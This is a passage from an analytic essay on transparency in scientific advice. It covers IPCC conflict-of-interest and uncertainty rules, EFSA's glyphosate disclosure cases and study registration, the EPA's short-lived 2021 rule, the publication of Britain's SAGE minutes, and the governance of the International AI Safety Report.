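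To deal with crises, the committee proposed an executive committee with three independent members, including people from outside climate science. The IPCC created the executive committee but filled it with its own elected leaders.

### Conflicts of interest

Critics had questioned Pachauri's roles as an adviser to energy companies and a member of their boards. The InterAcademy Council did not investigate those roles, but it recommended a strict conflict-of-interest policy for leaders, authors and review editors. The IPCC task group that drafted the policy looked at the rules international organisations apply to salaried staff and decided that such rules would put off volunteers.

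The IPCC's policy, last amended in Sofia (IPCC, 2024), separates conflict of interest from bias. A conflict exists when someone could gain directly and materially from what a report concludes. A strong opinion is a bias, which the IPCC addresses by putting people with different opinions on the same team. So years of campaigning for a carbon tax do not by themselves give a scientist a conflict, but a large holding in a battery company may.

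Lead authors, review editors and elected leaders declare their jobs, consulting, research funding, investments and patents on a form, and report any changes each year. Someone with a conflict can resolve it, for instance by selling shares or staying out of certain discussions. Anyone who does not resolve a conflict cannot take part. The only exception is an author whose contribution is unique and whose conflict the IPCC can manage. The conflict-of-interest committee must then publish the conflict and its reasons for tolerating it.

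All other forms are confidential, and the secretariat destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends. The coin-jar experiment gives some support to removing conflicts rather than just publishing them, but outsiders have to trust that the IPCC does remove them. The committee that decides hard cases consists of the panel's own elected leaders and two members with legal expertise from its parent organisations. The policy also does not cover contributing authors, who supply text on particular topics, or expert reviewers.

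### What "likely" means

The InterAcademy Council found that the 2007 reports often sounded more certain than their evidence allowed. The second working group had "high confidence", which then meant about an eight in ten chance of being right, that crop yields in some African countries could fall by up to 50% by 2020. It based this claim on a small number of unpublished studies. Authors could also justify high confidence by wording a claim vaguely. This one was almost impossible to refute, because a fall of 5% in two countries is consistent with "up to 50%" in "some countries".

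Guidance that the IPCC issued later in 2010, and still uses, gives authors two scales. The first, confidence, runs in five steps from very low to very high. Authors choose a step by judging how good the evidence is and how far the studies agree, and the steps no longer stand for numbers. The second scale, likelihood, is for outcomes defined well enough to have a probability:

| Term | Probability |
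|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The first working group's 2021 report uses both likelihood and confidence to describe the uncertainty in climate sensitivity, which is how much the world would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. The best estimate is 3°C. The likely range, which has at least a 66% chance of containing the true value, is 2.5 to 4°C. The very likely range, which has at least a 90% chance, is 2 to 5°C. The report assigns high confidence to the lower end of the very likely range but only medium confidence to the upper end. The evidence against a sensitivity below 2°C is therefore stronger than the evidence against one above 5°C, which matters to a government worried about the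 worst case.

The InterAcademy Council had doubted that anyone needs two scales. It asked why someone would say they have very high confidence that a double six is extremely unlikely, when they could just say that it is extremely unlikely. The objection is right for dice, because everyone knows the odds. But in the climate example, the second scale is useful because readers can see from it which end of the range could move as research continues.

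The committee also wanted numbers next to words such as "likely", citing studies in which people read these words very differently even with the definitions in front of them. The IPCC's summaries mostly put the percentages in a footnote. This is a strange choice, since numerical ranges reduced trust in a source very little in the experiments described earlier.

### From nomination to approval

A report starts with a meeting that drafts its outline, which governments then approve. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the working group's elected leaders choose a team for each chapter. Before 2010, few people knew why some nominees were chosen over others. Scientists from developing countries told the InterAcademy Council that their governments sometimes put politics ahead of qualifications. The rules now list what a team should balance, including expertise, region, gender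 and experience of the IPCC, but the leaders still choose among qualified people in private.

The authors write a first draft for experts to review. Anyone who declares relevant expertise can register as a reviewer, so critics don't need an invitation. Experts and governments then review the second draft and a draft of the summary. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IPCC Key points for understanding its role and functioning*, review editors advise the authors on handling the comments and confirm before publication that the process is complete. The leaders responsible for the report also pick the review editors, so the editors are less independent than their role suggests.

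Once the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' responses. This goes well beyond ordinary practice at scientific journals, and it provides the exchange of objections and replies that Goldman thought a layperson could learn from. But the record is very long. By the IPCC's count, the three main reports of the sixth assessment, published in 2021 and 2022, had about 780 authors and received nearly 200,000 comments, or roughly 255 for each author. The fourth assessment had received 90,000, which the InterAcademy Council already thought was more than authors could answer carefully. The Council suggested that review editors pick out the most serious objections and that authors answer those in detail.

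Published comments also don't show which papers the authors never read. Al Khourdajie (2025), in *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments*, cites an estimate that the IPCC's first assessment cited 60% of the climate studies in a large index of journals, and the sixth about 15%. Authors may be leaving out weak papers, as they should, but an outsider can't easily tell a paper they rejected from one they missed. The InterAcademy Council had suggested listing every paper a chapter team considered, which would make the difference clear. Al Khourdajie, who has worked on the IPCC's staff, thinks machine learning could help with the search, and says the panel was planning a workshop on whether to use it and with what safeguards. The reports are now also hard to check because of their length, with two of the three running to more than 2,000 pages and the other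 to more than 3,000.

Finally, governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line and must agree on every sentence. This step drew the most complaints in the InterAcademy Council's survey. Sessions last days and often end with an all-night meeting, which favours countries that can send large delegations. The authors are in the room and can refuse changes that contradict the chapters, although an author who works for a government may find it awkward to oppose its delegates. Politics can also affect what the summary emphasises without making any sentence false. The Dutch agency found that the second working group's 2007 summary dwelt more on the harm from climate change than the full report did.

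Defenders of line-by-line approval say that governments find it hard to disown a text they have agreed to, and most people who answered the survey thought this mattered. The press and public cannot attend the approval sessions, but Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service with writers in the room, publishes an account of the main arguments. Readers can also compare the draft sent to governments with the approved text, though they often have to guess the reasons for the changes.

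### Opening the scenario models

When governments ask how to keep warming below 2°C, much of the answer comes from integrated assessment models, which are computer models that combine the economy, energy, land use and a simplified climate. Modellers set a target, and a typical model searches for the cheapest way to reach it.

The result depends on what the modellers assume. One assumption is the discount rate, which sets how much less a cost counts if people pay it later. A high rate makes delay look cheaper. Another is how much carbon dioxide future machines and forests will remove from the air. If modellers assume a lot of removal after 2050, temperatures in the model can overshoot the target and come back down by 2100. Critics such as Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters argue that such scenarios make early emissions cuts look less necessary than they are.

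Nobody can yet check a model's projections for 2100 against what happens, so outsiders can only check how the model works and whether they can reproduce its results. Several critics have said that modellers made this too hard by documenting models poorly and burying value judgements in technical settings.

In *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Skea, Shukla and colleagues describe how the IPCC and the modellers responded. As the third working group's co-chairs and staff, they were hardly neutral, but they concede that published papers do not list all of a model's inputs, partly because there are too many, and that disclosure elsewhere is patchy.

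The IPCC produced its own scenarios until its 2007 assessment. After that, a consortium of modelling teams produced them and the panel assessed their work. For the sixth assessment, the third working group chose some chapter authors who had criticised the models in print, and added an annex on methods. It asked teams to deposit their scenarios in a public database with more of their assumptions, such as what each technology costs to build and run. The modellers put fuller documentation of 15 models on a shared website, and several teams released their code. The IPCC also promised to archive the data and scripts behind the figures in the working group's summaries for up to 10 years.

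These steps help different people. With the archived data, a journalist or a student can redraw a chart and check it against the numbers. Rerunning a model is much harder, and the makers of one open model warn that users need specialist knowledge and computing skills. Open code therefore mainly helps rival modellers, who are also the people most likely to find a mistake. The database can mislead anyone who just counts scenarios. A dozen teams submitted more than 400 scenarios for the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming. If the teams share an assumption about cheap carbon removal, agreement among the scenarios is little evidence that removal will be cheap, for the reason Goldman gave about followers of a guru.

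Skea and colleagues propose ways to judge whether all this has worked, including how many models are open, how much documentation is online and whether policymakers show that they understand the main choices. The last is a good, demanding test. Oddly, they don't also propose counting how often an outside team has rerun a model and got the same answer.

### Did trust recover?

The InterAcademy Council cited polls from early 2010 in which public confidence in climate science had fallen in Britain and the United States, and blamed the IPCC's poor communication for part of the decline. The timing makes it hard to say how much the glacier error mattered. In surveys by Yale and George Mason universities, the share of Americans who thought that global warming was happening fell from 71% in late 2008 to 57% around New Year 2010, just before the error made headlines. The share had risen to 61% by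 June 2010, and the InterAcademy Council did not report until the end of August, so the reforms cannot explain the start of the recovery. The survey question was also about warming, not the IPCC, which many respondents may never have heard of.

There is slightly better evidence that the IPCC became more trustworthy. No error in the two assessments since has caused a comparable scandal, even though the reports are longer and critics can search every draft and comment. That could be luck, or opponents of climate policy may now argue more about costs than about glaciers. The rules also only partly fix the main weakness of the 2007 assessment, because authors still have to read the objections and look up the papers, and with twice as many comments they have less time for each.

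## European food safety: publishing companies' studies by law

The IPCC mostly assesses research that anyone can look up. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on risks in the food chain, often depends on studies owned by the companies whose products it assesses. This is because EU law requires a company to show that a pesticide or food additive is safe before selling it. The company pays for the tests and chooses the laboratory, and for many years it could keep much of the report from the public.

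### Two agencies and one weedkiller

Glyphosate is one of the most widely used herbicides in the EU. In March 2015, while EFSA was reviewing it, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In November EFSA concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard. EFSA explained that the conclusions differed partly because it had considered studies that IARC had not assessed. But companies owned those studies and had not published them, so outsiders couldn't tell whether EFSA had better evidence than IARC or had been wrong to trust the companies. *Fragmented Transparency*, a legal article on EU agencies, reports concerns that industry had manipulated the studies.

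In March 2016, four members of the European Parliament asked EFSA for about 1,500 studies, according to the EU General Court's judgment in *Hautala and Others v EFSA* (2019). They later narrowed the request to the evidence on cancer, which included 75 unpublished studies. In December, EFSA released the raw data and tables of findings from these studies but withheld the sections that described the methods and discussed the results. It argued that the raw data were enough for critics to check its work, and that the companies had spent a lot of money on the studies.

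Raw data are much less useful without the methods. To interpret a table showing tumours in four of 50 mice at the highest dose, for example, a reader needs to know how the laboratory dosed the animals and which organs it examined. EFSA also refused to name the national experts who had taken part in the assessment or to release their declarations of interests.

According to the EU General Court's *Tweedale v EFSA* (2019), Anthony Tweedale, a Brussels resident, had asked even earlier, in April 2014, for two studies of pregnant rabbits. EFSA had used them to set glyphosate's acceptable daily intake, the amount a person can safely eat every day. He complained that the public summaries lacked the detail needed to judge whether the studies were reliable, and said that judging this was "not EFSA's job alone". EFSA refused him everything at first and released the raw data three and a half years later.

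### Why the court ordered disclosure

EU institutions can withhold a document to protect a company's commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in releasing it. Officials normally weigh the two interests, but under a separate regulation on environmental information, the public interest automatically prevails if the information "relates to emissions into the environment". The members of parliament sued over the 12 studies they considered most important, all tests on rats and mice, so the outcome depended on whether such tests relate to emissions.

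EFSA said that the glyphosate studies did not concern emissions into the environment, partly because the animals ate far higher doses than people would encounter. The EU General Court replied that farmers spray glyphosate on fields, that residues remain in plants, water and food, and that the public is entitled to information about an emission's effects as well as its quantity. Earlier judgments had excluded tests at doses well above those allowed in use, but the court looked at the purpose of these studies, which was to find out whether glyphosate causes cancer in people. It added that if the high doses made the studies purely hypothetical, they could not have shown that glyphosate was safe for humans. This is a good reply to EFSA, but it leaves unclear which high-dose tests a company could still keep secret.

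On 7 March 2019 the court annulled EFSA's refusals in both cases (European Ombudsman, 2019). EFSA called the ruling important because it gave agencies guidance on interpreting the law, according to FeedNavigator's *EU court overturns EFSA decision to withhold unpublished studies* (2019). The court did not decide whether EFSA was right about glyphosate and cancer. The European Chemicals Agency's risk committee had agreed in 2017 that the evidence did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen.

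The ruling applied to glyphosate because farmers release it into the environment, so the same reasoning might not cover an enzyme that stays inside a factory. The ruling also came too late to affect the European Commission's decision to renew glyphosate's approval, which had been made 15 months earlier. Anyone who has to request a document and then sue for it may get it only after the relevant decision has been made.

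### Catching the missing study

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1381 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) replaced disclosure on request with automatic publication of companies' studies. Its preamble cites a citizens' initiative to ban glyphosate, which confirmed public concern about secret industry studies. The rules have applied since 27 March 2021, according to *The European Transparency Regulation*, an overview by ANSES, the French food safety agency.

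Publishing the studies a company submits does not reveal the ones it left out. Suppose a chemical causes tumours, but so weakly that a single study has only a 50% chance of detecting the effect. A company that ran four such studies would have a 94% chance of getting at least one that missed the effect. It could submit only that study, and EFSA could check every line of the report without finding a fault.

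The European Union requires companies to tell EFSA about each study they commission or carry out to support an application. They must give its title and scope, the laboratory, the starting date and the planned completion date. A laboratory in the EU must separately report the same study and name its client. EFSA can then compare the application with the list of reported studies. If a listed study is missing from the application and the company has no valid justification, the application is invalid. The company can resubmit it with all the studies, but EFSA waits six months before considering it. The same delay applies if a company submits a study that it never reported. If EFSA discovers a gap during the assessment, it pauses the assessment until six months after the company submits all the data.

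This works because a company has to report the study before it knows the result. A company that wanted the option of hiding a study would have to leave it off the list from the start and persuade the laboratory to break the law too. If the result then turned out well, the company couldn't use it without a justification or a delay.

Companies can still get around the rule. A laboratory outside the EU has to report only if the EU has an agreement with its country. The list doesn't include a detailed plan of analysis, so a company could try several analyses after seeing the data and emphasise the most reassuring one. EFSA publishes the entries only after it receives a matching application. If a company abandons a product because of bad results, the public may never learn of those results, even though they could matter for a similar chemical already on sale.

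### What a company may still keep secret

Once EFSA accepts an application as valid, it publishes the file without the passages the company has marked as confidential, so outsiders can read most of the evidence before EFSA reaches a conclusion. EFSA then examines each confidentiality request and has ten weeks to decide. The company can ask EFSA to reconsider and can then go to court.

The general list of what a company may keep secret has four items:

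- how it makes the product
- commercial links between the producer or importer and the applicant
- its suppliers, market shares and business strategy
- the exact quantities of each ingredient.

The first and last items do not cover information relevant to safety. For every item on the list, the company must give verifiable reasons and show that publication could significantly harm it. EFSA can release even confidential information in an emergency, and it must publish anything in its conclusions that concerns foreseeable effects on health or the environment. Laws on particular products add further items, but the general list does not include the methods of an animal study, which EFSA had withheld in the glyphosate case.

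Companies may reasonably fear that rivals will copy studies they have paid for. Readers must agree to respect the owners' rights before they can see the files, and existing rules still limit rivals' use of the data in their own applications.

After publishing a file, EFSA asks the public whether other relevant studies exist. For renewals, it also holds an earlier consultation on the studies the company plans to run, while comments can still change their design. Criticism is more useful then than after a study is finished, especially if the study uses animals. In a serious controversy, the Commission can also ask EFSA to commission new studies at public expense.

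The regulation also requires EFSA to publish minority opinions, the names of everyone who attends its scientific panels' meetings, and the panel members' declarations of interests, which the IPCC keeps confidential.

### Results so far

EFSA issued 518 decisions on confidentiality in 2025, about two every working day, and had reorganised the work and added staff to keep up (EFSA, 2026). It also has laboratories audited, because a published report doesn't show whether the staff did what they wrote. In one of the 17 audits finished by the end of 2025, national inspectors could not confirm the study's claim that the laboratory had followed good practice. These audits can't be used to estimate the share of studies that are unreliable, because the sample is tiny and EFSA picked some of the studies for special checks.

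Businesses say the system is too slow. FoodNavigator's *EFSA puts F&B at ‘competitive disadvantage’* (2025) reports that long timelines lead companies to launch products outside the EU first, and that industry groups want to reshape the transparency rules. The European Public Health Association (EUPHA, 2025) also wants simpler rules, provided they preserve accountability.

In 2025, EFSA closed 358 questions about regulated products and had 1,043 still open, nearly three years of work at that rate. It met its deadlines for 69% of pesticide questions. EFSA attributes the delays largely to poor applications and a shortage of people to assess pesticides, and the number of open questions fell by 7% during the year, while the transparency rules were in force. Confidentiality decisions take up staff time, but these figures don't show how much faster EFSA would be without them.

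It is even harder to say whether the public trusts EFSA more. In its 2025 survey of more than 1,100 people who deal with it, 70% were satisfied with its risk assessments. Satisfaction was 88% among its partners, such as national authorities and scientific experts, but 52% among consumer groups, campaigners and academics. The latter groups are the most likely to read the newly published files. Their low score may not reflect distrust, because the survey also asked about speed and how well EFSA involves outsiders, the areas where it did worst.

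A more direct test of advance notification would be to count the applications that EFSA turned away because a study was missing. But a low number could mean either that companies had stopped hiding studies or that they had become better at hiding them.

### The American rule

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a transparency rule in January 2021. Its supporters, much like EFSA's critics, complained that regulators were relying on studies nobody else could check. The rule concerned dose-response data, which show how the risk of harm changes with the amount of exposure. If outsiders could not get the data behind an important study, the EPA would normally give that study less weight. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, the EPA called the final version much narrower than its 2018 proposal, but it still covered major regulations and influential information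 on the agency's website.

Opponents said the rule would sideline some of the best evidence on pollution, because studies of human health often use private medical records. The usual example is the Six Cities study of 1993, which followed about 8,000 American adults and linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so they could not simply publish the records. Removing names may not be enough, since a date of death and a home town can identify someone.

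Having an independent team reanalyse confidential data is an alternative to publishing it. The Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and carmakers fund jointly, arranged such a reanalysis for the same study, and in 2000 the team reported broadly the same results.

The rule lasted less than four weeks. The EPA had put it into effect on the day of publication by treating it as internal procedure. In late January, Brian Morris, a federal judge in Montana, ruled that this was wrong. The new Biden administration then asked him to strike the rule down, saying that the EPA never had the authority to issue it, according to E&E News' *Judge scraps Trump’s ‘secret science’ rule*. The US District Court for the District of Montana (2021) did so on 1 February. No court therefore decided whether regulators should discount a study because its data are private.

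### Who loses when the data stay closed

Under the European rule, a company that withholds its data delays its own application. A university study that finds harm does not have to be on EFSA's list, and EFSA can use it even if the company would rather it didn't. Under the American rule, a study with private data got less weight, no matter who ran it or why the data were private. The EPA generally needs evidence of harm before it can limit pollution, so weakening that evidence would tend to help polluters. The rule would also have given anyone who wanted a finding ignored a reason to keep its data private.

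The European rule can also exclude evidence, because a company's failure to report a study can make its application invalid. But the company could have reported the study, and the resulting delay hurts the company itself. The Six Cities researchers could not publish their records without breaking a promise to patients, and ignoring their study would have harmed people exposed to air pollution. A similar rule for AI could require developers to register safety tests before running them, whereas refusing to consider anything learned through confidential access to models would exclude much of the evidence about the newest ones.

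In May 2025 President Trump returned to the subject with an executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which directs federal agencies to rely on science that is, among other things, reproducible and transparent. Agencies must publish the data and models they hold behind influential findings, except where the law protects the information. As written, the order mostly requires agencies to disclose information, and it does not bar studies that use private records. But many scientists objected because political appointees oversee compliance and could dismiss inconvenient research as falling short of the standard. The order's effect depends largely on what an agency accepts as reproducible. Accepting only results that anyone can reproduce from public data would restore most of the 2021 rule, but a confidential reanalysis like the one in 2000 could also meet the standard.

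## Britain's pandemic advisers: from secrecy to published minutes

EFSA can spend years assessing a pesticide, but in early 2020 British ministers wanted advice on a new virus within days. They were about to order most of the population to stay at home. Much of the advice came from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), whose membership, papers and minutes the government at first kept secret.

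SAGE has no permanent members. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser convenes it for a particular emergency and chooses experts suited to it. SAGE advises ministers but does not make policy. It first met about Covid-19 on 22 January 2020, and was chaired by Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England. Over the next two years it met 105 times and more than 350 scientists contributed, according to the second report of the public inquiry into the pandemic (Hallett, 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). Sub-groups worked on specialties such as modelling and human behaviour.

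Participants at a SAGE meeting debated the science. Observers, mostly officials, were there to listen but could ask questions. The secretariat then wrote the minutes, which were SAGE's formal advice, and sent them around the government once the co-chairs had approved them.

### How the papers came out

Ministers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the 30 press conferences they held between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Nobody outside the government could check the claim, because most of that science was unpublished.

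Vallance told the inquiry that SAGE's practice was to release minutes only after an emergency had ended. SAGE had mostly dealt with short emergencies, so the delay had mattered little. In the pandemic, this practice could have kept the minutes secret for two years. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, was responsible for deciding whether to publish, and Vallance started the process that eventually led to that decision. The government released a first set of papers on 20 March, three days before the first national lockdown, and a second on 30 March. It still did not release the minutes or name SAGE's members.

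On 24 April 2020 the Guardian reported that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had been attending SAGE meetings. Hallett records that Cummings attended four in March and April, and that Ben Warner, another political adviser, observed many from 20 February onwards. She thinks it is useful for officials to hear the debate and report back to ministers. But at the time the public had no attendance list and no explanation of what observers were allowed to do, so people could easily suspect that Cummings was influencing the scientists.

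David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group called Independent SAGE, which broadcast its first meeting on YouTube on 4 May. The psychologist Susan Michie, who belonged to both Independent SAGE and SAGE's behavioural sub-group, told the inquiry that the official group's secrecy was the main reason for founding the new one. Also on 4 May, the government published the names of the SAGE participants who had agreed to be named.

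Pressure to publish the minutes continued. On 19 May Greg Clark, who chaired the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, wrote to the prime minister about SAGE's transparency (Research Professional News, *Science and Technology Committee inquiry calls for a better distinction*). Two days later a legal campaign group made a freedom-of-information request (Justice Initiative, *FOI request Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies*, 2020). On 29 May the government released the minutes of the first 34 meetings (Government Office for Science, *Government publishes SAGE minutes*, 2020). The effect of the outside pressure is hard to judge, because Vallance was also working from inside to get the minutes published.

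By then the minutes of the first meeting were 18 weeks old, and the country had been in lockdown for more than nine weeks. From that date the government usually published minutes and papers within two weeks of a meeting, unless they raised a security risk or ministers were still considering the related policy. The second exception could delay the advice people most wanted to see. On 21 September 2020, SAGE included a short "circuit-breaker" lockdown in a list of measures to consider introducing immediately. The government published those minutes on 12 October, the day Boris Johnson, the prime minister, announced a milder system of regional restrictions.

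### What a reader can learn from the minutes

The *SAGE 34 minutes* (2020), from the meeting of 7 May, open with a numbered summary. Its first point is that SAGE "reiterated" its advice to test healthcare workers extensively, including those without symptoms. The word shows that SAGE had given the advice before, so an opposition politician or a journalist could ask why the government had not fully acted on it. The summary attributes its points to the whole group, so readers can't tell who argued for them or whether anyone disagreed.

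This style goes back to a review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which recommended giving ministers a single, unified statement of scientific advice. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer during the Covid-19 pandemic, defended it at the inquiry. He said that a prime minister who received several conflicting opinions would ask his senior advisers which one to believe, and would end up relying on one person's judgement. Reaching a consensus took time, but one of the modellers' co-chairs said the delay was two days at most.

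Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who took part in the modelling sub-group, thought SAGE emphasised consensus too much, which gave ministers too few options. Whitty accepted that the minutes could have this weakness, but pointed out that ministers had other ways to learn the range of opinion. He and Vallance described it to them in person, and observers from ministers' departments had heard the debate. The public had neither source, so even after May 2020 it saw only the version of the advice that showed the least disagreement.

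Some minutes included a grade for how confident SAGE was in a finding, but most did not. IPCC authors had been grading their confidence for years, and Whitty told the inquiry that SAGE should have done so consistently from the beginning.

Minutes also don't reliably show what a group failed to discuss. John Edmunds, another modeller, said that he and his colleagues spent too little time on lockdowns in early March because they were unsure whether politicians would accept such radical measures. If the government had published the papers at the time, outside modellers might have noticed the gap while there was still time to fill it. This is a stronger argument for publishing quickly than any argument based on trust, because by the end of May readers could only point out what SAGE should have done.

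Outsiders needed the members' names before they could start to look for shared assumptions or data among the experts. Vallance and Whitty had drawn up the first list of experts quickly, and Vallance admitted a tendency to choose people who were already known. Leon Danon, who also worked on the modelling, said that teams from Imperial College London and the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine dominated the sub-group. If those teams shared assumptions or data, their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

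### Arguments for a closed room

In its publication scheme, *SAGE* (2020), the government defended the old practice partly by saying that the group needed a "safe space". Early in an epidemic, scientists have to guess, and many of their guesses will be wrong. The worry is that a scientist who expects to read her guess in a newspaper may hedge it until it is useless, or keep it to herself.

Minutes that don't name speakers avoid much of this problem, because readers can't connect a bad guess with the person who made it. Participants also had more reason to hold back in front of the prime minister's chief adviser than in front of readers who would see an anonymous summary weeks later. The inquiry heard that most SAGE participants would have welcomed publication. Hallett also judged SAGE's advice to be of high quality throughout the pandemic, and the government was publishing it for most of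 that time.

These replies don't settle the matter. Minutes don't record what people decided not to say, and scientists who feared exposure may have declined to join. Independent SAGE showed that scientists could discuss the pandemic on camera, but its members had volunteered to do so and didn't have to advise ministers on decisions that were still secret.

The danger to the scientists is a better reason for some secrecy. Many SAGE participants suffered abuse after their names became public. Whitty thinks the government should publish scientific advice by default. He also thinks naming advisers may do more harm than good if people threaten them or their families, or if the best scientists then refuse to help. But outsiders need the names to look for conflicts of interest. Asking each participant for permission to publish their name, as the government did in May 2020, is a reasonable compromise,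 though it lets an adviser with something to hide stay anonymous.

Some of the hostility had causes other than publication. Hallett suggests that ministers may have contributed to it by implying that scientists had dictated their decisions. In autumn 2020 the government also used draft worst-case scenarios, which showed how bad things could realistically get without countermeasures, to help justify a second lockdown in England. When the worst did not happen, newspapers and politicians attacked the modellers for making a bad prediction. A clear explanation alongside the numbers might have prevented some of this, but keeping the modellers' names secret would not have corrected the misunderstanding.

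The remaining argument is that ministers need time to consider options in private. If a paper on closing schools is published while they are still deciding, parents may take it for a plan. A short delay in publication mostly avoids this problem, but Northern Ireland went much further. Its government treats the papers that ministers discuss as confidential, and its health department did not publish the minutes of its own scientific group. Even the ministers making the decisions did not receive them. Arlene Foster, then first minister, told the inquiry that elected politicians should have been able to see the minutes and understand the reasons for any dissent. Hallett agrees that politicians should examine such material, but found no evidence that ministers there had asked for it.

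### "Following the science"

Hallett reports two main objections to the phrase. The first is that it implied science alone determined policy, when ministers also had to weigh jobs, schooling and what the police could enforce. The second is that it implied there was one settled scientific view, so people were confused when the advice changed. She concludes that the phrase obscured ministers' responsibility for their decisions. Vallance came to think that it conflated the advice with the policy. Hallett prefers "informed by the science", though she admits that this still leaves out the other things ministers had to balance.

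Published minutes make the claim easier to test. Clark, writing in LSE's *Between science and policy* (2020), called them essential for corroborating it. For example, anyone could see from the September minutes that SAGE had put forward a stricter measure than ministers chose. Ministers had to consider more than infections, so the difference doesn't prove they were wrong.

But the government published very little of the other advice it received. Economic considerations strongly influenced the decision to ease restrictions in summer 2020, and Hallett notes that publishing only the scientific advice could have made science look like the sole influence. The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, had no estimate of the overall cost of a lockdown to publish, and thought it impossible to produce a meaningful one. Saying so publicly would still have been useful, because both supporters and opponents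 of lockdowns were making confident claims about the cost.

### What the inquiries concluded and what the rules require

The advisers soon regretted the secrecy. Vallance told a House of Lords committee in July 2020 that it was "definitely a mistake", and Whitty called it an "error", according to Research Professional News' *Questions raised over transparency and next steps for Scientific Advisory Group*. When Clark's committee reported in January 2021, he said SAGE had begun with too little transparency but had improved, and that newer bodies such as the Joint Biosecurity Centre should be equally open, as quoted in Future Care Capital's *Cross-party MPs group praises UK scientists for response to COVID pandemic* (2021). In October 2021 a joint report by two Commons committees criticised "a degree of groupthink" between official scientists and the government. Independent SAGE's *Statement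 On The House Of Commons Report “Coronavirus* welcomed the criticism and the committees' call to publish advice rapidly.

In November 2025 Hallett went further, recommending that in a major emergency the UK government and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice and the minutes of expert groups as early as possible. They could make exceptions for good reasons such as national security, personal safety, commercial confidentiality or legal privilege.

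The Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026) accepts the principle but promises less. SAGE's guidance, updated in 2024, provides for publication "as and when appropriate". The Cabinet Office adds that officials will try to publish as soon as practicable, but that the government of the day should weigh the risks of disclosure against factors including public opinion. Public opinion is not among Hallett's examples, and its addition is worrying because a government could use it to hold back advice that would make its policy unpopular. The response also does not specifically commit to publishing economic advice.

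Britain's general rules for scientific committees are in the *Code of practice for scientific advisory committees and councils* (2021). Under an annex, the *Principles of scientific advice to government*, the government should publish scientific advice unless there are overriding reasons not to, and should explain its decisions publicly, especially when they go against the advice. Advisers should be free from political interference and may speak publicly about their advice, within normal limits of confidentiality.

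These principles date from 2010, so they already applied when the government was keeping SAGE's papers secret. They did little to prevent this because they let the government decide when to publish. The code is also guidance on good practice, whereas EU law sets when EFSA must publish a company's file. A British citizen who wanted SAGE's minutes in April 2020 could cite no comparable deadline.

### Did publication increase trust?

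Hallett writes that transparency builds trust, and that people's willingness to obey the restrictions depended on trust. She supports this with testimony from scientists and officials, but does not measure how the public reacted to the release of the minutes.

Polls from the time would be hard to interpret. The minutes came out a week after newspapers reported that Cummings had driven from London to County Durham during the lockdown, so any change in trust in the government could easily have been a reaction to that story. Comparing the four parts of the United Kingdom would be a better test. Wales published nearly all of its scientific group's documents from May 2020. Scotland published short summaries from the start but no full minutes until November, and Northern Ireland did not publish its group's minutes at all. If publication affected trust, Welsh trust should have moved differently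 from Scottish trust between May and November. But the two countries also had different leaders and restrictions, and a researcher would have to find out how many people in Wales knew the documents existed.

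## The International AI Safety Report

The British government commissioned a scientific assessment of AI in November 2023 and published rules on openness more than three months before the experts' first report came out. It had released SAGE's minutes only after months of pressure.

At the Bletchley Park summit, governments agreed to support an international report on the risks of the most advanced AI. Britain, as host, asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim report came out in May 2024, in time for a second summit in Seoul, and by Bengio's count more than 70 experts contributed to it. The first full edition followed in January 2025. Because AI was changing too quickly for a yearly report, the writers published two shorter updates in late 2025, the first on 15 October. The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026 and covers evidence published before December 2025.

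### Who decides the wording

The rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short list of principles and procedures. They let the chair set the scope, choose the writers and decide the final wording. For the 2026 edition, Bengio led just over 30 writers and had about two dozen senior advisers.

Governments have a smaller role. Each country invited to Bletchley can nominate one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, and so can the EU, the OECD and the UN. The panel meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. The chair and the secretariat try to bring its members to a consensus, but the chair decides if there is none.

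As of July 2025, the nominees listed in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* included professors, national science advisers, ministry officials and the chief technology officer of Sony. Some nominees also pass on other people's views. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, described himself as a conduit to the country's AI experts, according to Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), so a single name on the list can represent several people whom outsiders can't identify.

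The secretariat advises the chair on whom to appoint, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. Nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition work for the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests AI models. The other five work at Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report blurs the roles of its writing team and its advisory panel. The introduction describes a writing team of "over 100 independent experts" that includes the panel. A few pages earlier, the report puts the team at just over 30 members and states that the panel provided only technical feedback, which fits the rules much better. "Independent" is also an odd description of officials whom governments nominated, one of whom is chief scientific adviser to the British ministry that published the report.

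### Names and interests

According to the principles, reports should be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". The 2026 edition does well at identifying contributors. It gives an affiliation for almost every writer and senior adviser. It also lists 18 companies (including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and about 30 civil society organisations that reviewed a draft, as well as about 70 informal reviewers.

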